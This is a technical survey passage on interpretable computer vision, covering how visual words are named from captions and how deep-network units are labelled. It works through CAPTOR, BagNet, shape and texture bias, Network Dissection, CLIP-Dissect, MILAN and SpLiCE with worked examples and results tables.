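Researchers can use captions to name visual words without asking anyone to look at them. In 1999 Mori, Takahashi and Oka divided captioned images into grids, clustered the grid cells, and gave every cell all the words of its image's caption. If 80% of the cells in a cluster have the word "grass", it is a good candidate for that cluster's name. But captions don't specify where things are in an image, so a cell showing a tiger's stripes also gets the word "grass" if the caption includes it.

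Duygulu, Barnard and colleagues (2002), in *Object Recognition as Machine Translation*, addressed this with a method for learning a bilingual dictionary from translated texts. They divided 4,500 photographs, each with four or five keywords, into regions and clustered the regions into 500 types, which they called blobs. The algorithm starts with a rough table of how likely each blob is to produce each keyword. It then repeatedly uses the table to divide each keyword among the blobs in its image and recomputes the table from those divisions. In a photograph labelled "tiger" and "grass", the green blob is already linked to "grass" through other photographs, so the algorithm gradually assigns "tiger" to the orange striped blob.

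Of the 371 keywords, only 80 became the most likely name for a blob. Some of these worked well. In a hand check of 100 test images, up to 70% of the regions named "ocean" showed ocean. Others failed because the keywords rarely occurred apart. Foals almost always appeared with grass, so it was impossible to tell from the data which region was which. Duygulu and colleagues also found words that their features could not distinguish, such as "eagle" and "jet", which both appear as large dark shapes against the sky. Merging such words into groups improved the predictions.

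Labels can also influence the clusters. Rizoiu and colleagues built a separate vocabulary from the images carrying each label and then merged the vocabularies. They also discarded regions that looked more like regions from images with other labels. This improved classification, the measure they used to judge the vocabulary.

### CAPTOR

Yoshai and Shaked (2026), in *CAPTOR*, brought caption counting back in November 2026 with features from modern networks. For everyday photographs, their system clusters DINOv2 patch vectors from 15,000 captioned images in COCO, a collection that also has outlines of the objects. It describes each image by the share of its patches that belongs to each visual word. The signature of a term *t*, such as "cat", has one entry for each visual word *k*:

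s_t[k] = (average share of *k* in images whose captions mention *t* − average share of *k* in the other images) / standard deviation of the share of *k*

The visual word most closely tied to "cat" had an average share of 7.1% in images whose captions mentioned a cat and 0.006% in the rest.

Raw signatures can't be compared between common and rare terms, because an average over a few images can be large by chance. "Person" appeared in 46.5% of the captions and had a largest entry of 0.631, while "handbag" appeared in only 34 captions and reached 3.57. To correct for this, the system shuffles the captions among the images 200 times and records the largest entry each time. It then divides the real signature by the value that 95% of the shuffles stay below. That value was 0.060 for "person" and 1.85 for "handbag", so the largest entry for "person" was 10.5 times the chance level and the one for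 "handbag" was 1.9 times.

To label a patch, the program looks up its visual word and picks the term with the highest corrected score. The full system combines four vocabularies and shares scores between similar patches in an image. For each term, Yoshai and Shaked divided the overlap between the predicted and true areas by the total area the two cover, then averaged the results over the terms. A perfect result is 1.

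| Test | CAPTOR | Compared method | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, cells mostly covered by one object | 0.565 | ProxyCLIP, which uses CLIP's text encoder | 0.502 |
| The same | 0.565 | Talk2DINO, trained to link text to DINOv2 | 0.566 |
| COCO, every pixel including background | 0.350 | Talk2DINO | 0.448 |
| Breast cancer slides | 0.497 | Text encoder of CONCH, a pathology model | 0.337 |
| Lung cancer slides | 0.325 | CONCH's text encoder | 0.384 |

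For the slides, CAPTOR used CONCH's image encoder but took its names from 32,463 captioned pathology figures. It also works with image encoders that have no text encoder. With UNI, a network trained only on slides, it scored 0.456 on the breast images, while CONCH's text encoder scored 0.324 on the same coarser grid.

Many of the errors resemble the confusion of foals with grass. CAPTOR labelled 55% of microwave cells as "oven" and 60% of cup cells as "dining table", because captions often mention these things together. When it also had to label the background, it labelled snow as "skis". On the lung slides, it labelled 48% of the supporting tissue around tumours as "tumour". The visual words separated the two tissues, but pathologists use "tumour" for the whole lesion in their captions, so counting words in those captions often gave the supporting tissue that name too.

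### Better features or a better vocabulary?

Most of the improvement in naming probably comes from the features. Yoshai and Shaked applied Mori and colleagues' 1999 statistic to their clusters from a modern network, DINOv2. Without the shuffling correction, it scored 0.505 on COCO, almost matching ProxyCLIP's 0.506 on the same images. Inside the full CAPTOR system it scored 0.555, close to the 0.567 of their own formula. The choice of network also matters. With the same pathology captions, CAPTOR scored 0.521 on breast tissue with CONCH's image encoder, but 0.456 with UNI and 0.299 with Phikon, both trained only on slides.

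Nearly all of CAPTOR's advantage on the breast slides comes from grouping patches into visual words, rather than from how the words are named. When Yoshai and Shaked kept these words but named them with CONCH's text encoder, the score was 0.495, practically the same as with counted names. Applying that text encoder to individual patches gave at most 0.337, even when scores were shared between similar patches in the same way.

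None of these experiments uses the same counting method for both SIFT and DINOv2 clusters, so they can't show exactly how much each change contributed to the improvement since the 2000s. They also measure agreement with annotations, so it would take a new experiment with people to find out whether the clusters are now easier to recognise than they were for Freytag and colleagues' participants.

### Mapping growth patterns in lung cancer

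*Bag-of-Visual-Words for Spatial Mapping of Lung Adenocarcinoma Growth Patterns* (Ardan, Oreiller and Müller, August 2026) used visual words for a task whose output a specialist could check. Lung adenocarcinoma grows in five patterns, two of which, solid and micropapillary, are linked to worse survival. Pathologists usually report only the dominant pattern on a slide, although its distribution also matters for prognosis.

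The system starts from 168 reference regions, each labelled with one of the five patterns or as normal tissue. It divides each region into 36 tiles, computes a vector for each tile with a pathology network, and clusters the vectors into 6 to 18 visual words. It then averages the visual-word histograms of all regions with the same label to get a prototype for that label. To analyse a new slide, the system moves a region-sized window across it and gives each position the label of the nearest prototype. The labels therefore name mixtures of visual words, and the individual words have no names. This suits the task because a growth pattern is an arrangement of cells that extends over several tiles.

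Ardan and colleagues tested three networks on 87 patients who had not contributed reference regions. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two classes. For tumour against healthy tissue, the best version used 16 words and reached 0.974, while a conventional classifier trained on averaged tile vectors reached 0.987. The same network reached 0.765 with 12 words and 0.795 with 18, so 0.974 is an optimistic estimate for anyone who has to choose the vocabulary size in advance.

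For tumour grade, the system classifies a patient as high-grade if any region is solid or micropapillary. Its best balanced accuracy was 0.729, compared with 0.678 for the conventional classifier on the same network. It found 14 of the 19 high-grade patients, while the conventional classifier found 9, but it wrongly flagged 19 of the 68 low-grade patients, while the conventional classifier flagged 8. The conventional classifier scored slightly higher on macro-F1, which also penalises false alarms, at 0.685 against 0.671.

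The main benefit for a pathologist is being able to trace the grade to particular places on the slide. If the system classifies a tumour as high-grade, the pathologist can find the regions it labelled solid or micropapillary and look at the tissue. A second map shows how much closer each region was to its nearest prototype than to the second nearest. On the two slides that Ardan and colleagues present, the uncertain regions lie mostly along the borders between patterns, as one would expect. But a computational researcher without formal pathology training selected the reference regions, and Ardan and colleagues leave formal assessment of the maps by pathologists to future work.

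## How much of a deep network can a bag of local features reproduce?

BagNet is an image classifier that scores small patches of a picture for every class and averages the scores. Brendel and Bethge designed it in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* (2019) to combine the accuracy of a deep network with the simple arithmetic of a visual-word histogram. Like a histogram, the average ignores where the patches lie. But BagNet learns its patch descriptors from labelled photographs, whereas the early visual-word systems used hand-designed ones such as SIFT. Because BagNet scores each patch separately, its accuracy indicates how much of ImageNet a model can solve without relating distant parts of a picture.

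### Scoring one patch at a time

BagNet is a modified ResNet-50. Many filters in an ordinary ResNet-50 cover 3 by 3 positions, and each layer of such filters widens the area of the picture that an activation depends on. Brendel and Bethge replaced most of them with 1 by 1 filters, which combine only the numbers at a single position. In BagNet's three versions, a final activation vector depends on a patch 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The largest patch covers about 2% of a 224 by 224 picture.

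The network turns each patch xₚ into a vector f(xₚ) of 2,048 numbers. The score for class *c* is

s_c = (1/N) Σₚ w_c · f(xₚ) + b_c

where N is the number of patches, w_c holds the 2,048 weights for the class, the dot stands for a weighted sum, and b_c is a constant. Each patch therefore adds exactly w_c · f(xₚ) / N to the class score, and no pixel outside the patch affects that amount. Suppose an image has four patches that score 8, 4, 0 and −2 for "zebra". The average is 2.5, of which the first patch contributes 2. Replacing it with a patch that scores 0 lowers the zebra score by 2, whatever the other patches show. In the real network the patches overlap, so changing one pixel affects every patch that contains it.

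A class activation map also splits the score exactly, but an ordinary network's vector at one position depends on a much larger part of the picture than a BagNet patch. With BagNet, a person can look at the patch and see everything that went into its score. But a deep network still turns each patch into a vector, and the formula does not explain why a patch scores 8. Brendel and Bethge use "interpretability" only for how evidence from the patches is combined.

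The table shows how often the right class was among a model's five highest-scoring classes on ImageNet. The figures for BagNet-9 and ResNet-50 come from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018).

| Model | Widest patch | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best classic bag-of-features systems | Varies | Up to 75% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 pixels | 70.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 pixels | 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet |
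| BagNet-33 | 33 pixels | 87.6% |
| VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network | No limit set | 90.1% |
| ResNet-50 | No limit set | 92.9% |

The gap is wider when only the first guess counts. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) later found that the three BagNets got 41%, 55% and 61% of first guesses right. BagNet is also slower than ResNet-50, processing about 155 images a second compared with 570, because it keeps a finer grid of positions.

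### What the patches reveal

To find out what BagNet had learned about a class, Brendel and Bethge collected the patches that scored highest for it. Many of the patches for the tench, a large fish, showed fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. Text was the main evidence for "book jacket", so the model also responded to T-shirts and websites with writing on them. The model classified one photograph of a cleaver as "Granny Smith" because the green edge of a cucumber looked enough like an apple.

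The exact size of the patch scores mattered little. When Brendel and Bethge replaced each score with 1 if it was above a threshold and 0 if it was below, the top-5 accuracy of BagNet-33 stayed within 3 to 4% of normal for some thresholds. The class score is then the share of patches that count as evidence for the class, which is close to a histogram with one visual word per class.

BagNet is still used where the location of the evidence matters. For example, *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025) describes a system that diagnoses a muscle disease using BagNet-33 for local features and a second network for the wider context.

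### Do ordinary networks add up patches too?

Brendel and Bethge then tested whether ordinary networks behave like BagNet. In one test, they scrambled each image with a texture-synthesis program, which broke up the objects but kept the local features roughly the same. The accuracy of VGG-16 dropped only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled images very hard to recognise. The program may have favoured VGG-16, because it matches statistics of the activations inside a VGG network. It does not work well with ResNets or DenseNets (another family of deep networks), so the test provides little evidence about them.

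Another test measured whether distant parts of an image affect the score independently. If hiding a zebra's flank lowers BagNet's zebra score by 2 and hiding its head lowers it by 1, hiding both must lower it by 3, provided the two regions are far enough apart that no patch includes pixels from both. In general,

s(x) − s(x with all regions hidden) = Σᵢ [s(x) − s(x with region i hidden)]

Brendel and Bethge hid about a quarter of each image, in squares separated by gaps of the same width, and computed the correlation between the two sides of this equation. VGG-16 showed little interaction between parts more than 30 pixels apart, while deeper and more accurate networks showed more. The correlation is a lenient measure because it would be perfect even if hiding all the regions together always had half the effect the sum predicts.

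The masking test checked whether the networks depend on the same parts of an image. It covered the 100 squares of 8 by 8 pixels that ranked highest by BagNet's patch scores, about an eighth of the picture. It also chose squares with four attribution methods, which compute a heatmap from the tested network itself. The table gives the average probability the network still assigned to its original answer, so lower values mean the covered squares mattered more.

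| Tested network | Squares chosen by BagNet-17 | Squares chosen by the best attribution method |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

BagNet picked out important regions at least as well as methods with full access to the tested network. The models also tended to do poorly on the same classes, and the class scores of BagNet-33 correlated at 0.88 with those of VGG-16.

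Brendel and Bethge conclude from these results that many ImageNet networks at least partly follow a bag-of-features strategy. The independence test supports this most directly because it measures how evidence combines. Agreement in errors is weaker evidence, since some classes are hard for any model. The masking test shows which parts of an image contain the evidence, but not how the network uses it. Hiding a bicycle's wheels would hurt both a model that counts wheels and one that checks whether the wheels are attached to a frame.

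### Texture or local shape?

Geirhos and colleagues reached a related conclusion using pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When an ordinary ResNet-50 named one of the two, it chose the shape only 22% of the time, while people nearly always did. After training on ImageNet pictures repainted in random styles, which made texture useless as a clue, the same architecture chose the shape 81% of the time. BagNet-9 could not adapt in this way, and its top-5 accuracy fell from 70.0% on ordinary images to 10.0% on repainted ones. The preference for texture therefore depends heavily on the training images. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) reports that further training on ordinary ImageNet photographs made the shape-preferring ResNet-50 choose texture 79.7% of the time.

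Pictures with conflicting clues show which clue a model follows, but not how much it relies on each one in a normal photograph. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) therefore removed one kind of information at a time from 800 photographs. They shuffled the tiles of a 3 by 3 or 6 by 6 grid, smoothed away fine texture while keeping the main edges, or removed the colour. The table shows how much of their original accuracy 20 people and several models kept.

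| | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, not texture, and that better training reduces this reliance. Their result is compatible with a bag of local features. They shuffle the tiles of a 6 by 6 grid, and each tile is only 37 pixels wide. Nearly every 33-pixel patch would cross a boundary between tiles, so BagNet-33 would lose most of its intact patches too. The shuffle also creates artificial edges, which may themselves cause errors.

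Jiang, Luo and colleagues (July 2026) objected in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* that shuffling may destroy more useful information than smoothing does. They used blur to remove texture and a warping grid to disrupt shape. They then compared the two at settings that reduced the separation between classes by the same amount, measured with hand-designed image features. All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from the blur, which suggests that they rely more on texture. But blur also damages local shape. By Burgert and colleagues' measure, it preserved 66% of an image's structure, compared with 80% for their smoothing filter.

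Some of this disagreement is about what "texture" means. In Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*, the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte says that one can think of texture as shape at a fine scale. BagNet can use both fur and the outline of an eye, as long as they fit inside a patch, but it cannot use the arrangement of parts across the whole object.

### Newer models use the arrangement of parts

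Doshi and colleagues tested this ability with visual anagrams, pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A model scores a point only if it recognises both pictures, and guessing among the nine categories would get both right about 1% of the time.

| Model | Both pictures recognised |
|---|---|
| BagNet-9, BagNet-17 and BagNet-33 | 3%, 1% and 6% |
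| ResNet-50 | 17% |
| Vision transformer trained on class labels | 24% |
| DINOv2 | 61% |
| SigLIP, trained on images and text | 78% |

SigLIP and the vision transformer trained on class labels had almost the same ImageNet accuracy, at 75% and 76%. They must have reached it in different ways, which accuracy alone does not show. Because the two models are the same type and size, the comparison also suggests that training matters more than the transformer design.

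Doshi and colleagues then altered self-attention inside DINOv2. When they limited each patch in a middle layer to information from patches one or two steps away, the anagram score dropped sharply. Blocking the nearby patches instead made almost no difference. DINOv2 therefore needs long-range connections to recognise these pictures, and a sum of independent patch scores cannot reproduce those connections.

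Other recent studies also find that newer models use shape more. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise the usual shape-bias score because it is a ratio, so a model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. They tested shape and texture in separate pictures and found that DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, preferred shape, while an ordinary ResNet-50 had almost no preference. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that guidance from language during training shifted models from texture towards shape. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that after random textures replaced the original ones, linear classifiers could still separate objects from their backgrounds using most transformers' activations.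 This shows that those transformers encode shape, but not that their answers depend on it.

### Bag-of-words networks

BagNet has no list of visual words and never assigns patches to clusters. Two patches of zebra stripes get slightly different vectors, and nothing in the model marks them as the same kind of thing. Brendel and Bethge considered adding an explicit vocabulary but saw no benefit for interpretability. Without a vocabulary, a person can see which patches supported "zebra" but has to work out by looking what they have in common.

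Nakka and Salzmann (2019), in *Interpretable BoW Networks for Adversarial Example Detection*, build a visual vocabulary into the network and pair each word with a picture. They first train an ordinary classifier and use k-means to divide its pooled image vectors into the same number of clusters for each class. For each cluster centre, they then use a separate image generator to search for a picture whose pooled vector is close to it. They use that picture's vector, instead of the centre, as the codeword bₖ.

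For a new image, the network uses soft assignment to divide each position among the codewords, with weights proportional to exp(−α‖xᵢ − bₖ‖²), where xᵢ is the activation vector at position i and bₖ is codeword k. Nakka and Salzmann set α to 100, so a codeword whose squared distance is 0.05 smaller than another's gets about 150 times as much weight. The network averages these weights over all positions, and a newly trained final layer computes the class from the averages. To explain an answer, the network displays the picture of the codeword with the highest average.

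The new network, which uses the vocabulary, was about as accurate as the original on four collections of small images. It scored 87.95% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles, compared with 87.54% for the original, and at most 0.6 percentage points lower than the original on the other three. The two networks could still give different answers for some images, so the codewords explain the new network but may not explain the original.

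Nakka and Salzmann also tested the codewords on adversarial examples, images with small changes designed to cause a wrong answer. An attacked picture of a car may still look like a car while its strongest codeword shows a ship. A second network, trained to detect such mismatches, ranked a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random normal one at least 96% of the time. So the codeword pictures do change when the answer changes. But each codeword belongs to one class and shows a whole object, so an explanation like "this is a car because it resembles this car" does little to identify which features mattered. The method also requires training an image generator and running a separate search for every codeword, although the finished network only has to store the codewords.

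### Inference graphs

In *Inference Graphs for CNN Interpretation*, Konforti, Shpigler and colleagues (2021) leave the network unchanged and build a separate vocabulary for each of several layers. In each layer, they cluster the activation vectors from all positions with a Gaussian mixture model, which gives each cluster a spread as well as a centre. Each cluster is a visual word, and each position gets the word that fits it best.

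The program then links the words of one layer to those of the layer below. To explain a word *s*, it looks at the area of the lower layer that feeds into it and gives each lower word *t* the score

score(t) = Qₜ × log(P(t | s) / P(t))

where Qₜ is the number of times *t* occurs in that area, P(t | s) is how common *t* usually is beneath *s*, and P(t) is how common it is in general. Suppose "vegetation" fills 10% of all positions but 40% of those beneath "grassy head". With 20 occurrences it scores 20 × log 4, or about 28 with natural logarithms. A word that is equally common everywhere scores zero. Starting from the predicted class, the program keeps the few highest-scoring words in each layer and works down towards the pixels.

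For "pineapple" in VGG-16, the graph connected the class to words that Konforti and colleagues named "grassy head" and "pineapple body", and connected "grassy head" down to vegetation, green texture and diagonal lines. When VGG-16 mistook one pineapple photograph for a swing, the graph linked the error to a rope-like vertical shape, sand and foliage.

Konforti and colleagues trained a linear classifier on histograms of the visual words to show that the words preserve the information the network uses. With about 50 words from the last convolutional layer of a small ResNet, the classifier came close to the network's 8.8% error rate on CIFAR-10. Those words often occurred in images of several classes, which suggests that the network combines different parts of an image instead of recognising the whole object at every position. However, the clustering used the class labels, so the words may separate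 the classes better than they describe the network's own groupings. The links between words are also based on co-occurrence, so testing whether "vegetation" produces "grassy head" would require altering the vegetation activations and checking whether "grassy head" disappears.

The main practical limit is memory. A vocabulary for all of ImageNet would need thousands of words per layer, more than Konforti and colleagues' graphics cards could hold. They therefore build a separate model for each class they want to explain, which also includes the classes the network confuses with it. As a result, "vegetation" in the pineapple graph and a similar word in a zebra graph are different clusters, and a person would have to compare their example images to decide whether they represent the same thing.

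## What do individual units respond to, and how are they put into words?

The units of a trained network already form a rough vocabulary, so no clustering is needed. The task is to find what each unit responds to and describe it in words. In a convolutional network, a unit produces one number at each position in an image, and these numbers form its activation map. If the map is high on wheels and low everywhere else, "wheel" is a reasonable label. A person can often guess the label by looking at the images that activate a unit most, but one layer may have hundreds or thousands of units, so researchers have automated the labeling.

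### Matching units to labelled regions

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compared units with a probe dataset called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For most concepts, Broden marks the exact pixels where they appear.

For each unit, the program sets a threshold that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, counting every position in every image. It enlarges the activation maps to the size of the images and marks the pixels above the threshold. It then compares unit *k* with concept *c* by intersection over union:

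IoU(k, c) = Σ |Mₖ ∩ L_c| / Σ |Mₖ ∪ L_c|

Here Mₖ is the set of pixels the unit marks in an image, L_c is the set labelled with the concept, and the sums run over the images.

Suppose two photographs contain wheels. In the first, the unit marks 6 pixels, the label "wheel" covers 8, and 4 pixels belong to both sets, so the union has 6 + 8 − 4 = 10 pixels. In the second, the label covers 10 pixels but the unit stays below its threshold, so the intersection is 0 and the union is 10. The score is the total intersection divided by the total union, (4 + 0) / (10 + 10) = 0.2. Marking pixels outside the label and missing pixels inside it both lower the score.

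Each unit gets the label of its highest-scoring concept, provided the score exceeds 0.04. This threshold is low, since two regions of equal size exceed it when 8% of each overlaps the other. But a unit that marks only 0.5% of all pixels can't score well on a concept that covers a large share of them. A colour that covered 20% of all pixels could score 0.025 at most, so no such unit would be labelled with it. Bau and colleagues found that changing the 0.04 threshold changed the number of labelled units but not the ranking of the networks they compared.

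They checked the labels on an AlexNet trained to classify scenes. Online workers saw 15 images with a unit's most active regions highlighted and voted on whether a phrase described most of those regions. The table covers only the units that people could interpret. The division into types comes from *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the study.

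| Layer | Units people could interpret | Colour, texture or material | Part, object or scene | Human-written label accepted | Network Dissection label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 55 | 2 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 100 | 26 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 110 | 137 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 100 | 158 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 43 | 151 | 91% | 71% |

Units in early layers mostly respond to colours and textures, and those in later layers to objects. The automatic labels were also best in the last layer, but good labels for 71% of 194 units cover only a little over half of the layer's 256 units.

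The network learned its object units without any object labels. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, found a similar pattern in VGG-16, using a segmentation model instead of human annotation and a threshold of 1%. Units in the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Units two layers earlier matched 28 kinds of object and 25 parts. One unit in the last layer located aeroplanes, although the training labels were scenes such as "airfield" and "runway". It outlined them poorly, with an IoU of 0.09, but it was still a good detector: a threshold on its peak activation separated ImageNet's aeroplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy.

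The same study tested whether these units matter by forcing some of them to output zero. The four most important units for "ski resort" had labels for snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without them, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0% (guessing would give 50%). Removing the top 20 reduced it to 53.5% but barely changed accuracy over all 365 scene types. This shows that the network needs those units to recognise ski resorts, though "snow" may not fully describe what the snow unit contributes.

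### Are the network's own axes special?

Labelling units makes sense only if they are better candidates for labels than arbitrary directions. An earlier study had found no difference in meaning between single units and random combinations of units, so Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the activation vectors of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. The rotation made each new axis a weighted sum of all 256 units but preserved the distances and angles between vectors. If concepts lay along most directions, the new axes would have matched about as many concepts as the original units, but they matched 80% fewer.

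The rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it. Zhou and colleagues retrained the later layers on rotated activations and reached 51.7% accuracy on scenes, compared with 51.9% without the rotation. A network can therefore work equally well whether or not its concepts line up with its units. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, likewise sharply reduced the number of concepts matched by units but left accuracy about the same.

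What the units represent also depends on the training task. For example, a network trained to colour in black-and-white photographs had almost no units for colours, presumably because it never received colour as input.

### Concepts spread over several units

The rotation test compares units with random directions, not with the best direction for each concept. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, made that second comparison. For each Broden concept, they learned a weight for every unit in a layer and predicted the concept's pixels from

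M = σ(Σₖ wₖ · 1[Aₖ > Tₖ])

The bracket is 1 where unit *k* exceeds its threshold and 0 elsewhere, and σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Setting one weight to 1 and the rest to 0 gives a single-unit detector like those of Network Dissection. Fong and Vedaldi also trained classifiers that decide whether a concept occurs anywhere in an image.

On held-out images, the weighted combination of units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer outlined 76% of concepts, and detected the presence of 88%, at least as well as the best single unit did. Most of the exceptions were very small objects or concepts with few training examples, for which the extra weights led to overfitting. Detection reached full accuracy with about 50 units for most types of concept and about 15 for scenes. Outlining needed 8 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours.

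Units are also shared between concepts. One AlexNet unit responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, a pattern that is easy to describe but doesn't correspond to any single animal. In the first layer, about 15% of the units each outlined at least 20 concepts better than any other unit in that layer. Some sharing is unavoidable there because the layer has about one unit for every 11 concepts.

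These results are compatible with the rotation test because single units match concepts better than random directions do, but directions fitted to a concept usually match it better still. Adding the fitted weight vectors for "grass" and "blue" and subtracting the one for "green" gave a vector whose nearest concept was "sky", although the cosine similarity was only 0.17.

### Choosing a word with CLIP

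Network Dissection can use only concepts that someone has marked in images. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) removes the need for marked images by using CLIP, the model that places images and texts in one space. The method takes any collection of images and any list of words, by default the 20,000 most common English words. CLIP scores how well each word matches each image. The method then records the unit's average activation on each image and picks the word whose scores best fit those activations.

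A plain cosine similarity between the two patterns worked poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit. The better formula starts from the images that activate the unit most, B:

score(word) = log p(word | B) − λ log p(word)

The first term is high when CLIP assigns the word to all of these images. The second lowers the score of words that would fit many other units in the layer.

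Suppose B has two images, λ = 1, and CLIP gives each image a probability of 0.4 for "animal" and 0.3 for "zebra". Multiplying the probabilities across the two images gives 0.16 for "animal" and 0.09 for "zebra". If the average products over the layer's units are 0.08 and 0.01, dividing by them gives ratios of 2 and 9, so the unit gets the label "zebra". The version that Oikarinen and Weng recommend uses the top 100 images and gives the highest-ranked ones slightly more weight.

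Oikarinen and Weng checked the labels on the final layer of ResNet-50, where the right answer for each unit is the name of its class. When the word list consisted of the 1,000 class names, their method labeled 95% of the units correctly, compared with 16% for cosine similarity. On a scene classifier whose class names also appear in Broden, it labeled 58% correctly, compared with 44% for Network Dissection. But these units are easier to label than most, because each was trained to detect exactly one named class. Oikarinen and Weng also judged the descriptions of 500 randomly chosen units and considered 65.5% a good match.

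The method labelled five layers of ResNet-50 in 4 minutes, while Network Dissection took more than 4 hours. But the method averages over each unit's activation map, which discards where the unit was active and makes small or simple patterns harder to name. It also depends on what CLIP has learned, so it may fail on specialised images, such as astronomical ones.

### Writing a caption for a unit

A single word may not be enough to describe a unit that responds to, for example, the upper edges of round objects. MILAN, presented by Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, generates a short phrase instead. It takes the 15 images that activate a unit most, hides everything outside the active regions, and passes the masked images to a captioning model. Like CLIP-Dissect, it favours descriptions that fit these regions better than regions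 in general.

According to *DeViL* (2023), a later captioning method, MILAN's captioning model is trained on more than 50,000 human descriptions of such regions, collected from several known networks. *CoSy* (2024), a study of how to evaluate unit labels, notes that the need for these descriptions limits MILAN on tasks they don't cover.

Researchers check MILAN by comparing its phrases with what people wrote for the same unit. Some pairs match closely, such as "hands of a person" and "human hands". In others MILAN's phrase is narrower, such as "dog noses" where a person wrote "noses", or "grass" where a person wrote "green animals and plants". Oikarinen and Weng found MILAN's labels sometimes very accurate but often too general. For instance, a version trained only on ImageNet networks labeled a bus unit "vehicles". Agreement with a human description is also a limited test, because the person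 who wrote it, like MILAN, saw only the unit's top images.

### Writing a whole image vector as a list of words

If concepts are spread over many units, a program can describe the whole vector instead of naming its coordinates one by one. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) does this for CLIP. It approximates an image's vector *a* by a weighted sum of the text vectors of ordinary words, which form the columns of a fixed matrix *D*. The weights *c* minimise

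‖a − Dc‖² + λ‖c‖₁, with every entry of c at least 0

Like the objective Vondrick and colleagues used to invert HOG descriptors, this one balances the accuracy of the sum against the length of the list. The lower limit of zero rules out descriptions that subtract one word from another, such as "animal minus horse".

If the word vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, each weight is the dot product of the image vector and the word vector minus λ/2, or zero if the result is negative. Suppose a photograph has dot products of 0.6 with "zebra", 0.3 with "grass" and 0.05 with "wheel", and λ = 0.2. The output is "zebra 0.5, grass 0.2", without "wheel" because its weight is zero. Real word vectors aren't all at right angles, so a program has to find all the weights together.

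The short list loses some accuracy because the weighted sum only approximates the original vector. If the photograph's vector has length 1, its cosine similarity with the two-word sum is only 0.67. A classifier that used the sum would lose whatever the words left out. Lowering λ recovers more of the vector but makes the list longer. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) classes SpLiCE as a way of interpreting CLIP rather than a classifier. Used this way, SpLiCE leaves CLIP's answers unchanged, but the list may omit information that affected them.

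### Why a plausible label can be wrong

A unit's strongest activations are a small and unusual sample of what it does. Fong and Vedaldi found that the best single unit for "dog" or "train" marked nothing in many images that contained one, because its activation never reached the threshold. When they sampled images from the whole range of scores, not just the top, the single unit's outlines made sense only near the upper end. Oikarinen and Weng add that some units may do different things at different levels of activation, which no single label can express.

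Tests of labels can share this weakness. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues (2025) put 19 existing evaluation methods into one framework and ran two sanity checks on their scores. One check removes correct labels for a concept and the other adds wrong ones, and a useful score should fall in both cases. Many common scores failed, including all those that consider only inputs that strongly activate a unit.

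Suppose a unit is highly active on 10 images, all of zebras, in a collection with 100 animal images, 12 of them of zebras. Both "zebra" and "animal" describe all 10 images, so a score based only on those images rates the labels equally. Intersection over union, counted in images, gives "zebra" 10/12, or 0.83, and "animal" 10/100, or 0.1. The workers who voted on Network Dissection's labels saw only the 15 top images for each unit, so their votes also can't show whether a label is too broad.

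Missing words cause a different kind of error. If a unit responds to something that Broden doesn't include, Network Dissection gives it either no label or the nearest available one. For example, it labeled one AlexNet unit "crosswalk", while people described it as "horizontal lines". A longer word list can help. When Oikarinen and Weng extended theirs from 3,000 to 20,000 words, the labels for ResNet-50's final layer came closer in meaning to the class names. But some visual properties have no common name, so no list includes them.

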